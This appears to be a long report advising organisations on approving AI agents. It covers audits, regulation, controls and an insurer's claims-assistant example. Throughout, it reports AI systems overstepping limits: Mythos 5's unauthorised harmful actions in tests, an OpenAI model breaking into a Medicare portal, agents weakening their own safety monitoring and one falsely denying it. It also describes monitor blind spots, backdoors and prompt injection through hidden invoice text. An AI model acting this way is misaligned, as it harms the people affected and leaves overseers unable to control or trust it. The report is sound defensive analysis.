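Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal the misbehaviour. None of the tests had combined mixed evidence about whether the setting was real or simulated with an exercise that could not be solved within its permitted scope. When Anthropic later built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other incident of similar severity. The misbehaviour was therefore rare because the situation that triggered it was rare, and a few tests of that situation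 would have found it when a thousand more of the usual tests probably would not.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to hack anything and safeguards that were off in these tests are on. That seems reasonable for an assistant that summarises CVs. But the behaviour doesn't require a connection left open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions there. In September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low instead of very low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

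In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, presumably meaning that the agents pursued their tasks too stubbornly, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

A deployer's review would have had little chance of predicting any of this behaviour. Earlier system cards had described milder recklessness, but even Anthropic did not expect anything this severe. A review could, however, have caught the conditions that let the behaviour do damage. Trying to open an outside website from the agent's machine takes a minute and should have revealed the open connection. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. For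 cases like OpenAI's, a reviewer can check whether the agent's account can change or stop the agent's monitoring. The false denial is a good reason to keep logs where the agent can't alter them, and to believe them over the agent's report.

Instructions are a poor substitute for such limits. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 during a replay that only the named systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. A rule at the top of a long task might have even less effect, though Anthropic tested reminders only near points where the model had taken harmful actions.

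Reviewers should also ask what a supplier's monitoring examines. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The cybersecurity classifiers that Anthropic ships with Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

### Ordinary software can hide faults too

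An experienced security reviewer could object that none of this is new. No test proves that a program is free of faults, and organisations approve software every day without reading its code. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars even detected when the car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test.

Much of what a deployer does to secure other software also works for a model. The deployer can get the model from a source it can identify, limit what the model can reach, watch what the model does and prepare to switch it off.

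The comparison with Volkswagen fails when someone tries to find the fault, because investigators could read Volkswagen's test detector in its code. Microsoft similarly distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners can look for, from a poisoned model, whose weights contain no malicious code. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote their detector on purpose, whereas a model can have a fault that nobody intended, as seems to be the case with Mythos 5's recklessness.

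Misbehaviour is also harder to repair in a model than in ordinary software. A programmer who finds the faulty line can change it and check whether the failing test now passes. Anthropic had the weights, the training data and full transcripts, but still could not identify one cause. It found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a new test, but the sleeper agents show that a model can improve on tests and still keep the behaviour.

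A model is in one respect easier to inspect than an ordinary program, because a backdoor in a model often responds to inputs that are only close to its trigger. This gives a scanner more chances to find it than if it required an exact password, as a backdoor in a program can. The software around the model is ordinary software, so reviewers can check it in the usual ways.

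## Who could examine the model on the deployer's behalf?

Someone with access to a model's weights, training records and internal test results could check much of what the customer of a hosted service takes on trust. Model providers have all of this and share parts of it with a few outside testers and governments, but very little of what those outsiders learn reaches a deployer.

### What deeper access would add

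Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish four kinds of access. Black-box access means sending a model inputs and reading its outputs, as any customer can. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning or token probabilities. White-box access adds the weights and all of the model's internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, including training data, logs, internal documents and versions without safeguards. A deployer that runs open weights has white-box access but usually has little of the material about how the provider made them.

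| Claim | What a customer can check | What deeper access adds |
|---|---|---|
| The provider keeps customers' prompts out of training | The contract and the settings | Samples of training data, training logs and staff interviews |
| The service runs with the filters described in the system card | The service's answers | The live settings, to compare with those used in the tests |
| The service still runs the approved version | Whether the answers have drifted | A record of the examined model, to compare with the live service |
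| The model rarely follows hidden instructions | The card's results and the deployer's own tests | Unpublished results, repeats of the provider's tests and tests with safeguards off |
| The model has no planted trigger | Almost nothing | A scan of the weights and a search of the training data |

An outsider with the right records could settle the first three claims fairly well. The last two would stay uncertain even with full access. Anthropic had full access to Mythos 5 and still could not fully explain its recklessness.

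### The case for an outside audit

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors verify the safety and security claims of companies that build frontier models, which they define as those no more than a year behind the best. They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because some details should stay secret and others need an expert to interpret them. A company's own staff have the access but are under pressure to release on time. The paper's example is Boeing, which had come to certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself before two crashes killed 346 people.

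Deployers would benefit because they could all rely on one examination instead of each attempting their own. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit of the company selling the job-application assistant would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. Several of the paper's many authors could gain from more auditing, though the argument doesn't depend on their motives. They work for organisations that assess models, such as METR and Apollo Research, or that certify products, such as AIUC.

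The auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. A provider might run its main product carefully and give one customer a version with weaker safeguards. It might also change a filter or a routing rule after the audit, so that the system behaves differently even though the weights are the same.

The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The cost estimates are very rough.

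| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Interface access to several versions, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | A partial view of the model's workings, samples of logs and training data, incident records and wider staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, secret training and sophisticated fraud |
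| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The weights, the training data, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of that, plus hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several teams | Completely new ways of cheating |

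At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. The paper's sample conclusion for a three-week audit is "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The human resources office would learn almost nothing about malicious CVs from this.

AAL-2 would be much more useful to a reviewer. The auditor repeats a sample of the provider's tests, which might have caught the runs that Gray Swan mislabelled in Anthropic's earlier system cards. The auditor also takes a statistical signature of the model it examined and checks that the live service matches, which customers of a closed model can't do. A thorough scan of the weights for a planted trigger would probably require AAL-3.

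In January 2026 the authors considered AAL-1 feasible and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought early investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier models and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. If a supplier describes a model as "independently audited", a reviewer could ask which level the audit would meet.

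### What would make an auditor independent

Under the proposal, lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit, and other team members would disclose any they own. The audit firm would avoid depending on any one client, keep consulting separate from auditing and accept no fee that varied with the result. People moving between auditors and model providers would have to wait before working on the other side. Standard public terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

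Most of these rules respond to failures in financial auditing. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm was checking work it had helped design and had a lot to lose by objecting. AI auditors might find the rules harder to follow. Other fields treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence, but there are so few frontier companies that each could easily supply more than that share of a specialist auditor's fees. Many of the best-qualified people also hold shares in a company they might audit.

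### How far practice falls short

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field, most outside evaluators had the same access as the public. Those who saw a model before release rarely had more than a few weeks to test it, and often had only days. They worked under confidential contracts whose terms the model provider could largely shape. Their reports often left out prompts and settings, which made it nearly impossible for anyone else to repeat the tests. Evaluators also couldn't always be sure which model they were testing, because overloaded services sometimes substituted weaker models without telling them.

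A few examples were better. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and this review has been described as one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR has also read the unredacted version of a company's safety document, which allowed it to comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. A statement that they were reasonable lets a reviewer rule out that the company used redactions to hide bad news.

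Companies had promised little more in writing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). A company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

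The scores for outside checking were low. Only Anthropic and OpenAI reached 25% on independent verification that their security measures are sufficient, a score given for partial coverage with few details. Only OpenAI and G42 reached 25% on verification of safeguards against misuse, and both made the check optional. All 12 companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, so a reviewer who reads a favourable outside evaluation can't assume that the company would have allowed an unfavourable one to be published.

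These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, so its 34% applies to the old one. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice requires signatories to obtain independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors, so evaluators rely less on companies' goodwill. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. The fines could make companies' promises more reliable, but they also give companies a reason to keep those promises vague.

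### What governments examine

The European Commission has had the clearest legal powers to examine models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and order corrections, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

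Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The answers go to the AI Office, not to customers. The AI Office has also opened complaint channels, which likewise send information to the regulator. The supplier of the job-application assistant could use one to report a model provider whose documentation falls short, and the human resources office could use a general complaint channel. A published fine or restriction would be valuable evidence for a reviewer, but the absence of one means little while such a small team covers so many models.

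The Commission's powers also do not cover most products built on a model. National authorities will supervise high-risk systems such as the assistant, and the rules for those systems reportedly now start on 2 December 2027. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission their contact points for this work.

In the United States, pre-release testing is voluntary. An executive order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them to the public, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests concern the models' hacking abilities. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the testing framework but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date, according to Sherri Wang's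 *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026).

The framework was still secret in November. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration reached an agreement in September with a nonprofit that had sued under the freedom of information law, but that the White House's cyber office then declined to produce key documents. A reviewer who learns that a model has been through this process can't find out what the testers tried or what counted as a pass. The tests also measure what the model could do to other people's systems, not how a CV could affect the model, which is what the human resources office needs to know.

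Brundage and colleagues write that governments rarely publish their evaluations, and that the UK's AI Security Institute shares more than most about its methods and findings, though still a limited amount. A deployer could use this material to copy a method or learn of a weakness that a system card leaves out. Deployers may also benefit from unpublished evaluations, because British and American government testers have found problems that companies fixed before release.

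This testing depends on the cooperation of both the companies and the US government. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The companies had just released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. By 11 October the administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A reviewer should therefore check that the institute tested the exact version being deployed before counting its testing in the model's favour.

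### Objections to outside audits

Few deployers could afford even an AAL-1 audit, but a model provider could pay for one audit that all its customers rely on. If the model has 10,000 business customers, a $1 million audit would cost $100 per customer. Small providers would find an audit much harder to afford. The shortage of auditors may limit audits more than money does. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier models.

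Auditors with deep access could leak trade secrets or carry ideas from one client to a rival. The paper notes that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and possible buyers under strict terms. AI auditors could similarly work on the company's premises, or test a model inside protected hardware that keeps them from copying it. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried the second approach, but only on small systems that no customer uses. To protect secrets, a deployer would typically receive only a public summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. The summary would give the audit's scope, level and conclusions but might omit the success rate of prompt injection.

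The paper has no settled answer to the problem of auditors being paid by their clients, which AIUC-1's critics also raise. It suggests that insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy could pay instead, but recommends none of these because there is little evidence about how well they work. Changing who pays would solve only part of the problem. An evaluator funded by donations still needs the company's permission to see the next model, so it too has a reason to soften its criticism. A legal right of access would probably do more for its independence than a different source of money.

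Audits also go out of date. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. The paper proposes examining a company's governance once or twice a year, reviewing major releases as they happen and monitoring the live service automatically. A certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level when something important changed. This works well for findings about the organisation, because a company may use the same process to decide whether a model is ready through several releases. It works less well for findings about a model's behaviour, because nobody has yet agreed how large a change in the model should trigger a new audit.

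## On what conditions can a system be approved, and when should approval lapse?

A deployer usually has to decide whether to approve a system before anyone can show that the model will behave well. It can still approve the system soundly if the approval doesn't depend on good behaviour. The reviewer assumes the model will misbehave at some point and works out the worst it could do with the access it has. The deployer then reduces that access until the worst case is tolerable, and a manager accepts the remaining risk in writing.

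Security agencies recommend much the same starting point. On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published a guide to adopting AI agents. They advise assuming that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and putting containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency, according to Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*.

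David C, who doubts that developers will ever fully fix prompt injection, says that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. Reviewers therefore have to be able to refuse approval, even after they have added every available safeguard.

The business owner should sign a written acceptance of the risk that states the largest plausible loss, who would suffer it and when the approval expires. A deployer can fairly easily accept a financial loss of its own, but it has much less right to accept harm to its customers or job applicants, who never agreed to the risk.

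### What each control limits

Narrow permissions limit what a misbehaving model can reach. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists controls for systems of agents that would give each agent only the tools and data its task needs and keep passwords where the agent can't find them. An ordinary program can hold the password and add it when the agent makes a permitted request. But the model can still misuse the permissions its task requires. Permissions also tend to accumulate, because they are quick to add and removing one might break something.

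Separation keeps an outsider's text away from powerful tools. For example, one model can read an email and fill in a form with a claim number, a date and an amount. Ordinary software checks the form and passes only those fields to the program that prepares a payment. An instruction hidden in the email can't reach that program unless the form has a free-text field. The sender could still get the model to fill in a false amount.

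Output checks stop a bad result before it takes effect. A fixed rule, such as refusing any payment above the policy's limit, is dependable but catches only the cases someone anticipated. Filters that look for suspicious phrases are much weaker, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product whose seller claims it can stop prompt injection.

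Spending and rate limits cap the damage from a repeated fault, and they cap the model bill that an attacker or an agent stuck in a loop can run up. But a limit has to be higher than usage on the busiest normal day, so on a quiet day an attacker can go well beyond normal usage without reaching it, and small errors spread over many months never reach it.

Logs can limit how long harm lasts, though they don't prevent it. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early sign of one. The log helps only if somebody checks it or sets up an alert.

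An off switch also limits how long harm lasts. It has to stop the queue of pending actions as well as the model, and it can't recover money that has already been sent. Staff may hesitate to use it if they have no other way to do the work, so the deployer should practise both switching the system off and working without it.

### People who approve by habit

The six agencies want human confirmation for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, but this safeguard is easy to overrate. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) warns in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well so far. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* states that people can't continuously oversee every agent's work at scale.

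The best figures on how well users catch dangerous commands come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked users for permission before running commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show how carefully users checked, because most commands were probably safe. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

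The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the requests with an automated check. Still, an employee would have to be several times more careful than the testers to count as a strong safeguard.

The automated check stopped 937 (89%) of the same commands and missed only six that the testers caught. In a separate exercise by the safety company Apollo Research, the check initially missed 12% of deliberately difficult attacks, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. An outside test of prompt injection is weak evidence of what the check adds. None of the 720 attempts on each of three Claude models succeeded with the check in place, but only 0.09%, or about two in 2,160, had succeeded without it.

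People review requests better when the decision is worth their attention. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A deployer should therefore ask for confirmation rarely and show the person the facts that matter. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### An insurer's claims assistant

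Suppose a home insurer handles 100 claims each working day, with an average value of $800 per claim (the figures are invented). Its claims department wants an assistant that reads claim forms, repair invoices and email, summarises each claim and drafts the payment. A claims handler confirms each draft before the insurer pays. A supplier built the assistant on a hosted model.

The department has also asked for access to the whole claims mailbox and permission to reply to claimants and update their bank details. A criminal who took control of the assistant through a single email could then redirect other people's payments and have their medical letters sent out in replies. The assistant does not need to reply to claimants or update bank details to draft payments, so the reviewer removes both permissions and limits mailbox access to messages with a claim number.

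The assistant now supplies only a claim number and an amount, and the payment system looks up the account in the insurer's verified records. A claimant who wants to change accounts must ask an employee, who phones the number already on file. The reviewer also stops the handlers' screen from loading outside images automatically. Otherwise the model could put claim data into an image's web address, and loading the image would send the data to that site's owner.

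A claimant who is owed $900 could still hide text in the repair invoice telling the assistant to draft a payment of $4,900, and a handler who trusted the summary would pay it. For any draft above $1,000, the handler therefore has to type in the total from the original invoice before seeing the draft, and the software holds the payment if that total differs from the draft. A fake invoice could still get through, but that was also possible before the insurer had an assistant, and the usual fraud checks apply.

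The payment system enforces two more limits, which the assistant can't change. Drafts above $5,000 need a second handler, and total payments can't exceed $120,000 a day. If every draft on one day were wrong and the handlers confirmed them all, the insurer would lose at most $120,000 before the finance team checked the accounts the next morning. After a storm, the daily limit would hold up genuine payments, so a named manager can raise it for one day at a time.

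| Claim | Evidence | Who produced it | What remains unknown | Resulting condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier protects claim data | SOC 2 Type II report and contract | An accounting firm and the supplier | Whether the controls still work | Medical letters stay out of the assistant |
| The service runs the approved model | A dated version name in the service's records | The supplier and model provider | Whether anything behind the name has changed | Monthly tests and notice of changes |
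| The assistant drafts correct payments | Two wrong drafts in 630 past claims | The claims team | The error rate on unusual claims, such as those after a flood | A handler confirms every draft |
| The assistant ignores instructions in documents | System card and red-team report | The model provider and supplier | Whether a new attack would work | Bank details come only from verified records |
| The assistant can't release payments | Failed attempts from its own account | The security team | Whether a later update will change its rights | The team repeats the attempts after each update |
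| Handlers notice wrong drafts | 36 of 40 planted errors caught in a trial | The claims team | Whether their attention will last | Monthly planted errors, with retraining if handlers catch fewer than 80% |
| The model has no hidden trigger | None | Nobody | Everything | Limits on each payment and each day |
| Staff can stop the assistant | A drill that took six minutes | The operations team | Whether it would work at short notice | A named person on call and a drill every quarter |

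Software cancels the planted errors after the handler responds, so none of them results in a payment.

These limits don't protect claimants from underpayment. The assistant can overlook an item on an invoice whatever its permissions, and a cap on payments can't catch a payment that is too small. The reviewer therefore also bars the assistant from drafting rejections and requires a handler who hasn't seen its summaries to reassess 50 claims each month. The reassessments might reveal a common fault within a month or two, but a rare one could go undetected for much longer.

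The reviewer recommends a six-month approval for home claims only. The head of claims signs a statement that the insurer could lose $120,000 in a day and that some claimants may receive too little until the monthly check reveals a pattern. The insurer also has to decide how it would find and repay those claimants. If the head of claims won't sign, the reviewer should refuse the request.

### If the assistant sends the money itself

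Six months later, the department asks to let the assistant pay small claims without a handler. The model, supplier and documents are the same, but the reviewer can't simply extend the approval, because the handler was the only check on whether an individual amount was right.

| Condition | Handler confirms | Assistant pays |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | All home claims | Spoiled food and broken glass |
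| Largest payment | $5,000, or more with a second handler | $500 |
| Daily total | $120,000 | $12,000 |
| Payee | Any verified account | A verified account that has not changed for 90 days |
| Repeat payments | The handler decides | One automatic payment per policy each year |
| Human check | Every draft | A random tenth of payments, the next morning |

The limit of one payment per policy matters because an attacker could otherwise split a $5,000 theft into ten payments of $500. If the payment system enforces a daily limit $C$, and payments continue for $D$ days before someone stops them, the largest loss is

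$$L_{\max} = C \times D$$

If the assistant pays every day but staff check only on weekday mornings, a fault that starts after Friday's check could run for three days and cost $36,000. Stopping payments at weekends would cut that to $12,000, as long as the next check finds the fault. Checking a random tenth of payments would probably catch a fault that affects every payment but could easily miss one that affects two or three, so the reviewer adds an alert for unusual totals.

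Ordinary mistakes need a separate estimate. About 30 claims a day would qualify, and paying them automatically would save five hours of handlers' time, worth perhaps $200. At the error rate from the 630 test claims, mistakes would cost about $50 a day if each one cost the full $500. The test is also consistent with an error rate close to 1%, which would cost $150 a day. The expected saving is fairly small, and a cautious insurer could reasonably decide it isn't worth the risk of the larger loss.

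The test also covered claims of every kind, so the result may not hold for spoiled food. To find out, the insurer can have the assistant spend a month recording the payments it would make while handlers keep paying claims as before. This follows the six agencies' advice, as described in A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, to start with lower-risk tasks and expand in stages. If the assistant passes, the insurer could start with glass claims in one region.

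### When approval should lapse

An approval should lapse when the facts it was based on change, but it can lapse in part. If the supplier changes the model, the insurer could withdraw approval for automatic payment the same day and keep it for drafting, provided handlers go back to checking every invoice.

| Change | What it puts in doubt | What the deployer does before restoring approval |
|---|---|---|
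| New model version, filter or standing instructions | Test results | Reruns the fixed tests and reads the new system card |
| New tool or permission | The limit on possible harm | Repeats the access checks and recalculates the worst case |
| New data or kind of claim | Test results and the privacy assessment | Adds suitable test cases and consults the privacy team |
| Changed supplier terms | Findings on retention, subcontractors or liability | Compares the new terms with the conditions of approval |
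| An incident | Whichever control should have prevented it | Finds out whether that control failed |
| Expiry date | Anything that changed without notice | Reviews the whole approval |

FINOS similarly recommends new tests after "material changes", but the deployer has to decide what counts as material. That decision is best made before the first approval, because people who want an upgrade will tend to call it minor. The deployer can delegate small changes, such as rewording on-screen text, to the business owner.

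Version pinning makes some of these changes visible, as FINOS notes, because an application that is set to use a dated version doesn't switch to a newer one automatically. Customers of a finished assistant usually can't pin the model themselves and need the supplier to agree to do it.

A pin lasts only until the provider retires that version. The deployer should record the retirement date and start testing the replacement well before then, or it will have to use an untested model or go without one. A pin also may not cover the filters, the server software or the supplier's own instructions, so these can change while the model stays the same. An old version keeps its weaknesses, so a deployer that stays on it for stability may miss a better defence against prompt injection.

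A fixed set of tests can catch some of what a pin misses. The insurer reruns its 630 claims and the attempts to release a payment from the assistant's account every month and after every announced change. It needs a different error threshold for these reruns than for approval. If each draft independently had a 2-in-630 chance of being wrong, an unchanged assistant would make three or more errors in about a third of reruns, but six or more in fewer than one in 50. The insurer could suspend automatic payment at six errors and look into individual cases below that. It should also add new kinds of claim each year and keep enough old ones for comparison.

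### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic's customers lost access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within days of their release on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic received a government order barring foreign nationals from using them, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone.

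The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software flaws. Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms to follow (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

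A deployer that depended on Fable 5 by 12 June had adopted it within three days, probably without a full review. Some may not have known they were using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies are exposed if their software automatically adopts the latest model. The law firm suggests checking model names, aliases, routing and fallback settings for anything that still leads to a suspended model. Pinning the model version would have prevented the disruption only if the pinned version was older than Fable 5.

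Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, so switching was technically easy. But Greenberg Traurig warns that a substitute may need its own review because of customer commitments, rules on data or validation procedures. The insurer could avoid a rushed review by running its fixed tests on a second model at the time of approval. Its payment limits and verified bank details would work the same way with either model, unlike safeguards built into one of them. A second model from the same provider wouldn't help if the whole service went down. To prepare for an outage like that, the insurer needs a second provider, with a second set of contracts to review, or enough handlers to pay 100 claims a day by hand.

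Fable 5 also behaved differently when it came back, although its name hadn't changed. Anthropic had added a classifier to block the technique Amazon had found. The classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also diverted more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. A company that had tested a coding agent on 10 June would have needed to repeat the tests in July. McCann (2026) warned businesses in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* not to expect a simple return to normal after the 19-day suspension.

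Fable 5 also came with different terms. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customers' data with the model so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. A deployer whose approval depended on zero retention would have broken that condition by moving to the newer model.

### The Medicare portal

A second incident that June shows how long a deployer might wait if it relied on a developer to report misbehaviour. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. It asked the model to research government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures, so it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and ran commands there. OpenAI found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records.

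Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and messages that the government gave to parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

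OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. Other agencies waited longer to be told. OpenAI's models had also accessed the systems of a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, which the company notified on 18 September, and tried to get past access controls at a national health institute, which it notified on 24 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

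The first notice was also incomplete. In an email, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the company's later public statement, which lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no need to change its passwords.

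This breach did not occur in a customer's deployment, and OpenAI might find and report a fault in a commercial product sooner. It apologised for its handling of the breach in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It had also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, which sets out a voluntary procedure for investigating and disclosing misbehaviour. But a contract would not have helped Services Australia, because the model reached its portal from outside. Even a customer with a strict notice clause gets no notice until the developer discovers the problem.

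The delay would make $D$ much larger for the insurer. If it waited for a developer to report a fault and the report took as long as OpenAI's did, the assistant could make payments on 59 working days. At $12,000 a day, the largest loss would rise from $12,000 to about $700,000. The insurer therefore has to base its limits on how quickly its own staff can detect a fault, without relying on notice from outside. It should also give its suppliers a security address that someone monitors around the clock, and send a test message to it.

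News of such an incident shouldn't automatically end an approval. If the insurer's assistant ran on an OpenAI model, the reviewer would want to know whether that model also took unauthorised steps when a task was difficult, perhaps because an invoice was missing, but the reviewer had already assumed it might. The approval should lapse if the incident reveals a way around the insurer's controls or a kind of harm that the reviewer's worst case left out.

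### Staff who go around the review

Many business managers object that strict review makes an organisation less safe, because staff who can't get an approved tool will use an unapproved one. When an employee pastes a claimant's letter into a personal chatbot account, consumer terms apply to the letter and the insurer has no log of it. If 50 employees did this during a year-long wait for a decision, they might expose more data than a quick approval with a few conditions would.

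Some evidence suggests that people avoid safeguards that interrupt them. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission requests switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. The payroll company Gusto adopted the automated check partly because its engineers were tiring of permission requests and bypassing them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same "approval fatigue". The figures are only indirect evidence about staff who turn to unapproved tools, because these developers were skipping checks inside a tool they were allowed to use.

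The usual reply is to match the review to the risk. Georgia Tech, for example, quickly clears combinations its specialists have already accepted. After a one-day check, the insurer could let staff use a business chatbot for text without personal data. It could decide on read-only summaries of claims within two weeks, and only tools that draft or send payments would need the full review. Most employees would then have a useful, lawful tool while the harder cases are pending.

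A tier can be wrong because a department that wants a quick answer describes its request as low-risk, or because a harmless tool later gains access to email. The reviewer can reduce both problems by basing the tier on the data and permissions the tool actually has, and by reopening the decision whenever the tool gains a new permission. The insurer can also check whether slow review is driving its own staff to consumer chatbots. If visits to those chatbots on its network fall sharply after it approves a business one, slow review was probably part of the problem. If visits hardly change, staff may prefer the consumer tools for reasons a faster review wouldn't fix.
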